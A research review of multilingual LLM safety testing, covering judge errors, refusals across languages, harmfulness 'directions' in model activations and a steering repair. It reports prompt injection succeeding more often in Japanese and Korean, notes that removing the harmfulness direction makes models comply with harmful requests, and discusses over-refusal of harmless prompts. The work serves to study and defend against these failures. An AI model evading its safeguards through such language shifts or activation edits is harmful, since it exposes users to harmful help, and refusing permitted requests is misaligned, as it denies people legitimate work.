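| Prompt injection | 251 |
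| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

A prompt injection is text meant to override a model's earlier instructions, for instance to make it reveal a password. The group calls this category "jailbreaking", but it partly tests whether a model can tell which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The test made this harder by putting the original instructions and the attack in a single message.

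A third model judged every reply, and human annotators checked its labels. A reply counted as "acceptable" if it was relevant and didn't enable harm, whether or not it was a refusal. Where the model and the annotators disagreed, the results use the annotators' label.

Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model produced which results. On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of Model B's. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages, but stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. Prompt injection was usually the weakest category, and intellectual property the strongest. The pattern reversed for privacy, where English was about 8% below the best other language for Model A and 14% below it for Model B.

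The next table shows how often the judge disagreed with the annotators, along with the main findings for each language.

| Language | Judge disagreed (%) | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 | Prompt injection succeeded 63.7% of the time with one model (26.3% in English) and 33% with the other (23% in English) |
| Telugu | 15.0 | Invented or incoherent text; warnings followed by partial harmful instructions |
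| Mandarin | 10.6 | Warnings followed by partial harmful instructions |
| Farsi | 8.9 | Indirect refusals; unsafe details in some otherwise safe replies |
| French | 8.3 | Within about 1 point of English overall, but 8–10 points worse on prompt injection |
| Korean | 6.7 | 98 prompt injections succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Cantonese | 5 or less | About as safe as English, but few replies in Cantonese |
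| English | 5 or less | Privacy replies that gave a warning and then the information |
| Malay | 5 or less | Warnings followed by partial harmful instructions; mixing with similar languages |
| Swahili | 5 or less | Large differences between the two models, up to 31 points in one category |

The test differed by language. Cantonese had 148 prompts and Farsi had 248, and neither set included prompt injection, which makes up 36% of the full set and was the hardest category. An overall score for Cantonese or Farsi would therefore look better than one for Japanese even if the models handled all three languages equally well.

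### When the reply is in another language

The models often didn't answer Cantonese prompts in Cantonese. One model replied entirely in English to half of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. The other used English for 3%, Mandarin for 43% and a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin for 42%. Model B replied in English to 35% of the Farsi prompts. The safety results therefore show whether the models handled requests in Cantonese or Farsi safely, but they are much weaker evidence about the safety of what the models write in those languages.

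The language of the reply can affect safety. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested four commercial models on harmful requests in English, each paired with a web page in another language. The models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when required to reply in English and 57.4% of the time when required to reply in the page's language. Most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi.

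The language of the standing instructions matters too. When the researchers translated the instructions and tool descriptions, the four models fetched pages for 6 to 12 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Many tests, including Dahir's in Somali, keep the instructions in English, so their results may not reflect a product whose developer has translated everything.

The joint test also used results from a single run in each language, although the organizers had done some extra runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin and found them consistent enough. Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies per prompt, which is a better basis for measuring small differences.

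### Refusals the judge missed

The judge usually failed to detect a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start of the reply. English refusals often opened by saying that the model couldn't help, but Farsi ones tended to begin with an explanation and then decline. Other Farsi replies offered a legal alternative without explicitly declining. The annotator suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from their training data, because a blunt refusal can seem impolite in Farsi-speaking communities.

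This is a serious problem for any study that measures safety by counting refusals. If a model declined every harmful request in both languages, but did so late and politely in Farsi, the judge's scores would show a large safety gap that didn't exist.

Model A also made the opposite error in Farsi, where it was more cautious about intellectual property than in English and often refused harmless questions. This is only weak evidence of over-refusal, because it rests on one annotator's observations and Vij and colleagues give no rate. But the acceptability score couldn't have revealed the problem, because a refusal that enables no harm can count as acceptable even when the question was harmless.

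The judge also missed some harmful Farsi replies. In 21 of 496 comparisons, it marked the Farsi reply as acceptable when only the English one was. Usually, the Farsi reply was mostly safe but included an unsafe detail. For example, one reply refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps for sharing such information.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show how large such errors can be. These are the counts for 400 prompts per model.

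| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals found by annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals found by the judge | 67 | 150 |
| Unacceptable replies found by annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies found by the judge | 41 | 11 |

The judge's figures would give Model 1 an unsafe rate of 10%, half the annotators' 20%. Yet the judge agreed with the annotators on whether a reply was acceptable 90% of the time for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2. Agreement was high mainly because most replies were acceptable. A judge that approved every reply would have agreed with the annotators 80% of the time for Model 1 and 92.5% for Model 2.

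Errors like these can hide a gap between languages as well as create one. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 10% of the time in English and 18% in Japanese, and the judge flags nine-tenths of the unsafe English replies but only half of the Japanese ones. The measured rate would be 9% in both languages.

No single correction would work for every language, because the judge found too few refusals in Farsi and Japanese but counted significantly more than the annotators did in Swahili. Many benchmarks instead use safety classifiers as judges, and their accuracy can vary even more between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test that scored classifiers from 0 to 100% on how accurately they detect harmful text in the languages of Singapore. WildGuard's classifier scored 78.9% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3% on Tamil.

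### How reliable are the human labels?

Human reviewers disagree about these replies too. Four Korean reviewers often judged the same reply differently, and some changed their minds when they reread it. In several languages, few people checked each other's work. The annotators could also see the judge's verdict while labelling, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If so, the figures overstate the judge's accuracy.

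Annotators also seem to have treated warnings differently. They most often disagreed with the judge by rejecting replies it had accepted that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. But the Cantonese annotator accepted one such reply, about making fake videos of a public figure, because the written guidelines seemed to require it, though the annotator thought the rule questionable. If annotators in other languages rejected similar replies, some of the differences between languages come from the labels.

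Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote. Up to a fifth may therefore come from the people doing the labelling, which matters when the languages are only a few points apart.

### Not harmful, but not a refusal

In October 2026, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined how many answers labelled "non-harmful" were really refusals. The researchers gave models harmful requests in English with a translated web page, and required answers in the page's language. They then used a language model to sort answers that the main judge had labelled non-harmful into finer categories.

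Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, produced 200 of these answers in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer, and the rest were at least partly harmful after all. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were real refusals.

| Language | Small models: refused (%) | Small models: declined because of the language (%) | Small models: unusable (%) | Commercial models: refused (%) |
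|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 76.6 |
| Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 77.9 |
| Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 90.9 |
| Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 81.3 |

Refusals made up most of the commercial models' non-harmful answers even in Igbo, so the distinction matters most for models that handle a language poorly. No human checked the sorting, and the boundaries between categories are debatable. Some vague answers may have been deliberate attempts to withhold help. If those don't count as failures, the Chinese and Hindi figure falls from 51.5% to 34.5%.

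The small models also show how poor understanding can look like progress on safety. When the researchers translated the requests themselves, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, these models correctly summarized 99.2% of the harmful requests in English, but 10.0% to 48.4% in the lower-resource languages.

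CompositeHarm's results have a similar gap. Its judge assessed whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The two rates add up to 40–51%, depending on the language, so about half or more of the replies were neither. For example, one model, asked in Kannada for help with a phishing email, wrote about the Kannada language and the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka.

Shukla and colleagues treat this grey area as a breakdown specific to Indian languages and say it is much smaller in English, but their own figures show it is the same size in English and Gujarati, since refusals and harmful replies add up to 44.0% in both. They also compare their Indian-language results with another study's results for European languages, in which models refused 82.7% of English prompts. In their own test, models refused 39.3% of English prompts, less than the 43.8% for Hindi. Different test conditions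 could therefore explain most of the apparent drop in refusals from European to Indian languages. The rise in harmful replies within their own test, from 4.7% in English to 22.0% in Gujarati, is better evidence of a gap.

### What a sound comparison needs

To compare languages soundly, researchers should test the same models under the same conditions, with matched harmful and harmless prompts in every language. Native speakers need to check that each translation is still the same request and is still harmful, or harmless, in its new setting. Prompts that local people write from scratch are also valuable, but researchers should report those results separately, because harder prompts can make models look worse in one language than in another even when they handle both equally well.

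Researchers then need to count refusals, usable answers and off-target answers separately for each language. Mustafa and Wu recommend reporting results by language, measuring false positives, covering dialects, and using native data, local categories of harm and realistic test conditions. Their six principles don't include a separate count of off-target answers or a check of the judge in each language. Without both, researchers could mistake a model's confusion for safety even when they use a well-written native benchmark.

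To check a judge, people who can't see its verdicts should label a sample of replies in each language. The sample has to be large enough to contain some of the judge's mistakes. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five unsafe ones, too few to estimate how many the judge misses.

Detecting small gaps between languages also requires many prompts. If each language has its own set of prompts, researchers would need about 680 per language for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% unsafe answers in one language and 15% in the other. Using the same prompts in both languages usually reduces that number. Migone's unstable model rankings show that the test method matters as well as the number of prompts.

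Some studies don't need a judge for part of the comparison. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used software to record whether a model fetched a web page, so nobody had to interpret a reply in Igbo. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The similar rates for harmless requests show that the models weren't just fetching pages more often in Igbo. But fetching a page does no harm by itself, so a study still needs to examine what the models write next.

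Good tests cost money, especially when they cover many languages. RTP-LX paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages, and AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, involved more than 20 institutions. A test in one language, such as Dahir's in Somali, can be much smaller and still be useful.

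## Why does safety training in English carry over only partly?

Safety training in English carries over well to some languages and hardly at all to others. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the small Llama model refused 93% of harmful requests in English, 91% in French, 57% in Japanese and 10% in Amharic. Japanese is a high-resource language, so the amount of training text in a language can't be the whole explanation.

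Developers may do too little safety training in other languages, models may fail to detect harmful requests in them, or models may detect the harm and answer anyway. The evidence best supports a mixture of the last two. In many low-resource languages, models seem to form a signal of harm that is too weak to trigger a refusal. But in two 2026 studies, that signal was hard to find in some languages, and one of the studies directly conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' results for Amharic and Swahili.

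### Too little safety training in other languages

Developers often don't publish the details of their safety training, so it is hard to check how much of it happens outside English. Meta, for example, did not reveal which languages it used in the safety training of Llama 2. Yong and colleagues reviewed safety research and found that even high-resource languages other than English get minimal attention, but they counted research papers, not training examples.

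*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety test set, found some evidence that safety training in English generalizes to other languages, but concluded that developers still need to work on safety directly in those languages. *MPO* measured roughly how strongly three small open models favored a safe reply over an unsafe one to the same question. This preference was significantly weaker in lower-resource languages, which confirms that the training has less effect there but doesn't explain why.

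If missing data were the whole problem, training a model on the same examples in every language should fix it. Shen, Tan and colleagues tested this in *The Language Barrier*, using the 7B version of Llama 2 before any safety training. They translated a public set of safety examples to get the same data in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. The table shows how the model responded to harmful prompts after different kinds of training. The harmful rates exclude irrelevant replies.

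| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource (%) | Harmful, low-resource (%) | Relevant, high-resource (%) | Relevant, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning in ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| RLHF in ten languages | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

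Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in high- and low-resource languages. Supervised fine-tuning opened a 13-point gap between them, even though each language had the same examples. Training the model in a single low-resource language made it no safer in that language or any other.

RLHF failed because Llama 2 got almost no useful feedback in low-resource languages. The separate model that scores replies picked the better of two replies only 49% of the time in those languages, no better than a coin toss, compared with 63% in high-resource ones.

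Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably starts in pretraining, because the model is trained on too little text in these languages to learn much from safety examples later. This is plausible, but they used translation software to produce the examples, and a model learns very little from a garbled example in Kamba or Igbo. The experiment shows that equal amounts of machine-translated data don't close the gap, but good data written by native speakers might do better.

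They also tested the pretraining explanation by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 that had seen more multilingual text. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 2.4 points lower, but so was its rate in high-resource languages, so the gap didn't shrink.

The harmful rates are also a poor guide to how many harmful answers people would get. Meta's chat version gave relevant replies to only 37% of the low-resource prompts. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 21% of all prompts got a harmful answer in low-resource languages, compared with about 32% in high-resource ones. The model's tendency to refuse harmful prompts it had understood did not carry over from English.

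### How researchers look for a signal of harm

To find out whether a model recognizes harm, researchers examine its activations, which form a long list of numbers at each layer of the model. They build a harmfulness direction in four steps:

1. They run many harmful and many harmless prompts through the model, and record the activations at one layer for the last token (chunk of text) of each prompt.
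2. They average the activations of the harmful prompts, then do the same for the harmless ones.
3. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful average and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction.
4. They project a new prompt onto the direction by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. The total is the prompt's harmfulness score.

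direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has two activations instead of thousands, and that they average (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4. Harmful prompts score 5.8 on average and harmless ones 0.8, so the new prompt looks more like a harmful one.

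The direction captures any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including subject or style. A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses this information to generate its reply. To test that, researchers change the activations along the direction and see whether refusals change too.

### A direction that many languages share

The main evidence that languages share a direction comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate to create the PolyRefuse dataset. The harmless prompts are ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The researchers call the direction a "refusal direction" but construct it in essentially the same way.

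The refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Removing the English direction from the activations made models answer many more harmful requests in every language, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had a similar effect. Adding the direction made models refuse more, and in most languages they then refused nearly all harmful requests. Models therefore don't seem to learn a separate way of refusing in each language, which helps explain why English safety training carries over at all.

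The refusal directions may look somewhat more similar across languages than they are, because the team first discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse in each language. The directions therefore come from cases where safety training was already working. In Yoruba it mostly wasn't, and adding the English direction reduced the share of requests Gemma didn't refuse only from 58% to 28%.

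Wang and colleagues argue that refusals fail outside English because models don't separate harmful and harmless prompts clearly enough. They measured this with a silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance from its own group with that from the other group. If those distances are 10 and 12, the score is (12 − 10) ÷ 12, or 0.17. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

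| Model and measure | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: separation | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests not refused (%) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: separation | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests not refused (%) | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B: separation | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
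| Gemma-2-9B: harmful requests not refused (%) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 56.6 |

Only Gemma fits the explanation well. Llama and Qwen separate the two groups better in Yoruba than in German, yet they refuse far more in German. The team suggests that the Yoruba prompts score well because they form compact groups, even though the groups are close together. If so, the silhouette score is a poor predictor of refusal.

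Two other results better support the idea of a weak signal. The activations of harmful prompts that models answered lay between those of harmless prompts and those of harmful prompts that models refused. Shifting the activations of the answered prompts toward those of the refused ones made the models refuse nearly all of them.

These results describe the layer where the direction affects refusals most. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could detect harm but lose that information before it affects the reply.

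### A signal that is present but too weak

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to their 23 languages to check whether models detect harm in requests they fail to refuse. For each model, they built one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other 13.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. In several cases, the AUC was high in a language where the model refused few harmful requests.

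However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose the model in the earlier example refuses any prompt that scores above 4. In English, harmful prompts average 5.8 and harmless ones 0.8. In a low-resource language, they might average 3.3 and −0.7. A harmful prompt would still usually score higher than a harmless one, so the AUC could stay high, but most harmful prompts would score below 4, and the model would answer them.

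Changing the activations had the effects this account predicts. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly there.

The paper's title draws too sharp a distinction when it calls these "action failures, not representation failures". If a model refuses only when the harmfulness score is high enough, a low score is a weakness in how the model represents the request. The paper is most convincing in ruling out the stronger claim that the model doesn't recognize the harm at all.

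In the clearest failures to act, a separate classifier flagged a harmful prompt and the team added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. These cases made up 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, 50% of Llama's and only 6% of Gemma's. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were prompts the classifier had missed. The main cause therefore seems to differ by model.

Some of Qwen's failures to refuse may also come from poor command of the language. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts, but prompts that were flagged and still not refused made up 52% of all the harmful prompts. A model that writes very poor Amharic may be unable to produce a recognizable refusal, and because the judge labelled only refusals, an incoherent reply would count as a failure to refuse.

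A more serious objection is that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harmfulness. The harmful ones ask for help with things like hacking, while the harmless ones are everyday instructions, so a model could separate them by subject or vocabulary alone.

Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from MultiJail and IndoSafety. The best classifier for Gemma averaged 93% accuracy across the harmful and harmless groups on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, while the best for Llama averaged about 77% and 71%. But the harmless prompts were still ordinary instructions, so a better test would pair harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject, as TukaBench does.

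### Languages where the signal is hard to find

Ivanova points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Separation (silhouette score) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
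| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Here, poor separation and missing refusals mostly go together. The direction from Belarusian worked almost as well as the English one in most of the languages tested. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusals, even in their own languages, once Ivanova accounted for the model's low baseline refusal rate. If a model almost never refuses in Tajik, researchers may have too few examples of refusal to find a useful direction.

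Adding the English direction still greatly reduced the share of requests the model didn't refuse, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova emphasizes that this effect is weaker than in Belarusian, where the figure fell to 1%. But with the direction added, the model could refuse about half of the requests it hadn't refused before, which fits Aziz and colleagues' account fairly well.

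The signal may also appear at different depths in different languages. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, but the two were more alike in later layers. For Tajik, the best match with English came in an earlier layer. A study of only one layer could therefore miss a signal in another.

Ivanova's low silhouette scores are compatible with Aziz and colleagues' high AUCs because the two statistics measure different things. The silhouette score uses distances across all of the activations. Prompts on many subjects are scattered widely, so the harmful and harmless groups can overlap heavily overall even when one direction separates them. Ivanova didn't report an AUC, so her results don't show whether this happened in Bashkir and Tajik.

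Translation errors are another possible explanation, because they can make a harmful request harmless. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Conflicting results for Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* presents a harder conflict. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues studied small open models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English test set, and had native speakers correct the translations. Native speakers also rewrote each prompt to suit the local culture.

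The team measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts survives in another language:

retained share = (difference in average scores in the language ÷ difference in average scores in English) × 100

Both differences are measured along the English direction. In the invented example above, the English difference is 5.8 − 0.8 = 5, and the other language's is 3.3 − (−0.7) = 4, so the retained share is 80%. A negative share means harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. These are the results for the literal translations.

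| Retained share of the English difference (%) | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%, and native speakers also noticed that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Rewriting the prompts for the local culture barely changed the retained shares, so unfamiliar Western settings are unlikely to explain why they are so low.

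AUC can be fairly high even when retention is low. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages in English are five standard deviations apart, and the scores are normally distributed and equally spread out in each language. A language that retained 27% of that gap would then have an AUC of about 0.83, while one that retained 5% would have an AUC of about 0.57. A negative retained share would give an AUC below 0.5.

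The results for Amharic in Llama and Qwen, and for Swahili in Qwen, therefore clash with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUCs far above 0.5 for the same languages and model families. Differences in method could explain the clash:

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | ten high-resource languages | English only |
| Layer | the one where removing the direction reduced refusals most in each model | the same layer for all three models in the main results |
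| Harmful prompts | machine translations from PolyRefuse | translations of Do-Not-Answer, corrected by native speakers |
| Changed activations to test the cause? | yes | no |

Ivanova found that the signal peaks at different depths in different languages, which makes the choice of layer a strong candidate explanation. In Amharic, inefficient tokenization of the script probably also distorts the measurements, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge.

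Their own results also suggest that the retained share is an incomplete measure. A classifier they trained on English activations often labeled Swahili prompts in Mistral as unsafe, even though the retained share was negative. Models were also more likely to begin a standard refusal in Hausa (about 4%) than in the other three languages (about 0.2%), even though Hausa retained almost nothing of the English difference. These probabilities don't count refusals in unexpected words or another language, but they give little reason to treat the retained share as a measure of how often a model refuses.

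Oppong and colleagues interpret their findings as a failure to connect understanding to refusal. They cite a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. The reply shows that the model understood what the user wanted, but not that it registered the request as harmful.

### What would settle the disagreement

A single team would need to repeat both measurements at every layer, using the same models and the same matched, carefully translated prompts. If the AUC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, the model probably wouldn't be encoding the prompts' harmfulness, at least in a form this method can detect. If the AUC was high but the model rarely refused, the problem would be the strength of the signal or how the model uses it.

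The team should also exclude any request that the model can't summarize correctly in English. For the remaining requests, the team could raise the harmfulness score to its usual English level. If the model then refuses clearly, that would suggest the signal was too weak. Continued harmful answers would suggest that the failure happens later, and off-target answers wouldn't support either explanation.

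Testing a language in which refusals mostly work would also help. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the 8B Llama model refused 80% of harmful requests in Arabic and 71% in Thai, although Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable comparison language exists for models of this size. If either language also retained less than 10% of the English difference, low retention could not explain why models fail to refuse in Amharic.

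### Why models refuse harmless requests

A weaker signal of harm should make models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. That fits the lower refusal rates for TukaBench's harmless prompts in African languages. A weaker signal can't explain the cases where models refuse harmless requests more often in a low-resource language.

Single alarming words are a likely cause of over-refusal in any language, as the TukaBench team suggests, perhaps because they raise the harmfulness score of a harmless request. Two findings suggest that models rely on explicit wording. On IndoSafety, Aziz and colleagues' classifiers were weakest on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where requests tend to sound less dangerous than those about weapons. *All Languages Matter* found that the hardest prompts were those with no explicit violence, where a model has to work out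 that something could cause physical harm. Both findings concern harm that models miss, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

Alarming words probably aren't the only cause of refusals. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, gpt-oss often refused prompts even after the researchers replaced the harmful words. The model may have reacted to the sentence structure, which stayed the same, but some of the prompts may still have been harmful.

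The refusal rates in Yoruba are harder to explain. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions, yet Qwen refused 40% of them in Yoruba and Gemma 30%, compared with 10% for Llama. Yoruba is also an outlier among the low-resource languages, whose average refusal rate for harmless prompts falls from about 10% to 6.5% without it.

Models may refuse some ordinary Yoruba requests because they misclassify them as harmful. When Aziz and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from prompts that their classifier judged harmless, and added it to those judged harmful, Gemma's refusals of harmless Yoruba prompts fell from 30% to 20%. This suggests that a false signal of harm caused some of those refusals. But the same procedure raised Qwen's refusal rate from 40% to 48%. The judge also tended to count too many refusals, so some of those recorded may be replies in which the model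 said it couldn't understand the request.

There is less evidence about idiom and register. A phrase that is harmless to a native speaker may look threatening if a model takes it literally, and informal wording may be rare in the text used for safety training. Oppong and colleagues compared literal and localized wording, but only for harmful prompts. In a small comparison in Twi, models responded more severely or erratically to prompts from the standard test set than to ones with a familiar local setting. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar phrasing can affect how cautious a model is, but it doesn't show that idiom or register causes refusals of harmless requests.

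A direct test would have native speakers write several versions of each harmless request: with and without an alarming word, with and without an idiom, and in formal and everyday language. If models refused more often only when the alarming word was present, the word would be the likely cause. If they refused the plain versions just as often, as Qwen may do in Yoruba, poor comprehension would be a better explanation.

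## Can the gap be closed without refusing more harmless requests?

Developers can probably close part of the gap without refusing many more harmless requests, but only where a model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In six low-resource languages, the best-documented repair raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. Several other repairs appear to work well on harmful requests, but their main tests don't measure refusals of harmless ones.

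### When moving the threshold helps

To see why separation matters, suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses anything above 1.5. In English, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The model then misses 6.7% of harmful requests and refuses 6.7% of harmless ones.

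In language C, both averages are 1 point lower than in English. In language D, only the harmful average is lower.

| Language | Average scores (harmless, harmful) | Threshold | Harmful requests missed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| C | −1, 2 | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.6 |
| C | −1, 2 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| D | 0, 2 | 1.5 | 30.9 | 6.7 |
| D | 0, 2 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 30.9 |

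Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the model as accurate in C as it is in English, because recalibration can correct a shift in the scores. It can't restore lost separation between the scores of harmful and harmless requests, so in D the same change only trades one kind of error for the other. The best compromise in D is a threshold of 1.0, where both error rates are 15.9%, more than twice the English rate.

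A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish C from D, because the repair lowers the share of missed requests from 30.9% to 6.7% in both languages.

Using one threshold for several languages causes a different problem. If half the requests were in English and half in C, a threshold of 1.0 would give an overall rate of 9.1% for each type of error, but the model would refuse 15.9% of harmless English requests and miss 15.9% of harmful ones in C. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold for each language, never one based on pooled data. That advice comes from work on general text classification rather than safety, and it depends on software that identifies the language, which is less reliable for low-resource languages.

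Real languages are probably a mixture of C and D. In most of the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, the AUC was above 0.85, although harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Researchers still dispute why. If scores followed the bell curves in this example, an AUC of 0.85 would mean that even the best threshold misclassified about 23% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones, so perfectly recalibrating a single score would still leave many errors.

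### Recalibration with 32 examples of each kind

The repair that Aziz and colleagues propose uses more than one score and doesn't retrain the model. It has four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per language.
2. Combine the ten directions so that each new prompt gets ten scores.
3. Train a simple classifier on those scores, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and choose its threshold.
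4. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, add the shared harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely. If it labels the prompt harmless, remove that direction, which makes a refusal less likely.

The last step lets the method reduce over-refusal as well as unsafe compliance. The table shows averages for the six low-resource languages before and after the repair, with each model's selectivity in high-resource languages for comparison.

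| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity | Selectivity, high-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 → 90.8 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 60.1 → 79.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 → 48.0 | 5.9 → 6.5 | 26.6 → 41.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 → 62.7 | 13.5 → 20.2 | 15.3 → 42.4 | 84.7 |

The repair raised mean selectivity from 34.0 to 54.5. It closed about 60% of the gap with high-resource languages for Gemma, 40% for Qwen and a quarter for Llama. Qwen accounted for most of the increase in refusals of harmless requests. In Sinhala, for example, its refusal rate on these requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

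The examples in the target language matter most for Llama. When the team used only high-resource data, Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0, while Gemma and Qwen still improved. A developer with no labelled prompts in Khmer couldn't know in advance whether the repair would make a model better or worse.

Examples from another low-resource language can sometimes replace examples from the language being tested. The classifiers were scored on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Gemma's classifier averaged 0.912 when the added examples came from the language being tested and 0.908 when they came from a different one. Llama's average fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

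The repair could cause more over-refusal than 12.7% suggests, because the harmless prompts tested were everyday instructions. It might do worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in TukaBench. The harmless prompts that models newly refused after the repair were, on average, closer to the classifier's threshold than those they still answered, as you would expect if the repair mostly affects borderline requests.

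The evidence that models stay just as useful is also thin. The team tested four of the six languages with Global MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, and found almost no change in scores. But the models scored only 23% to 35% before the repair, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. The test also doesn't show whether the repair makes written answers less coherent.

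The unmodified models refused 6% to 16% of harmful prompts from IndoSafety, while the repaired models refused 60% to 89%. Adding the harmfulness direction to every prompt, without a classifier, led to slightly more refusals (62% to 93%), but it would also make the models more likely to refuse harmless requests.

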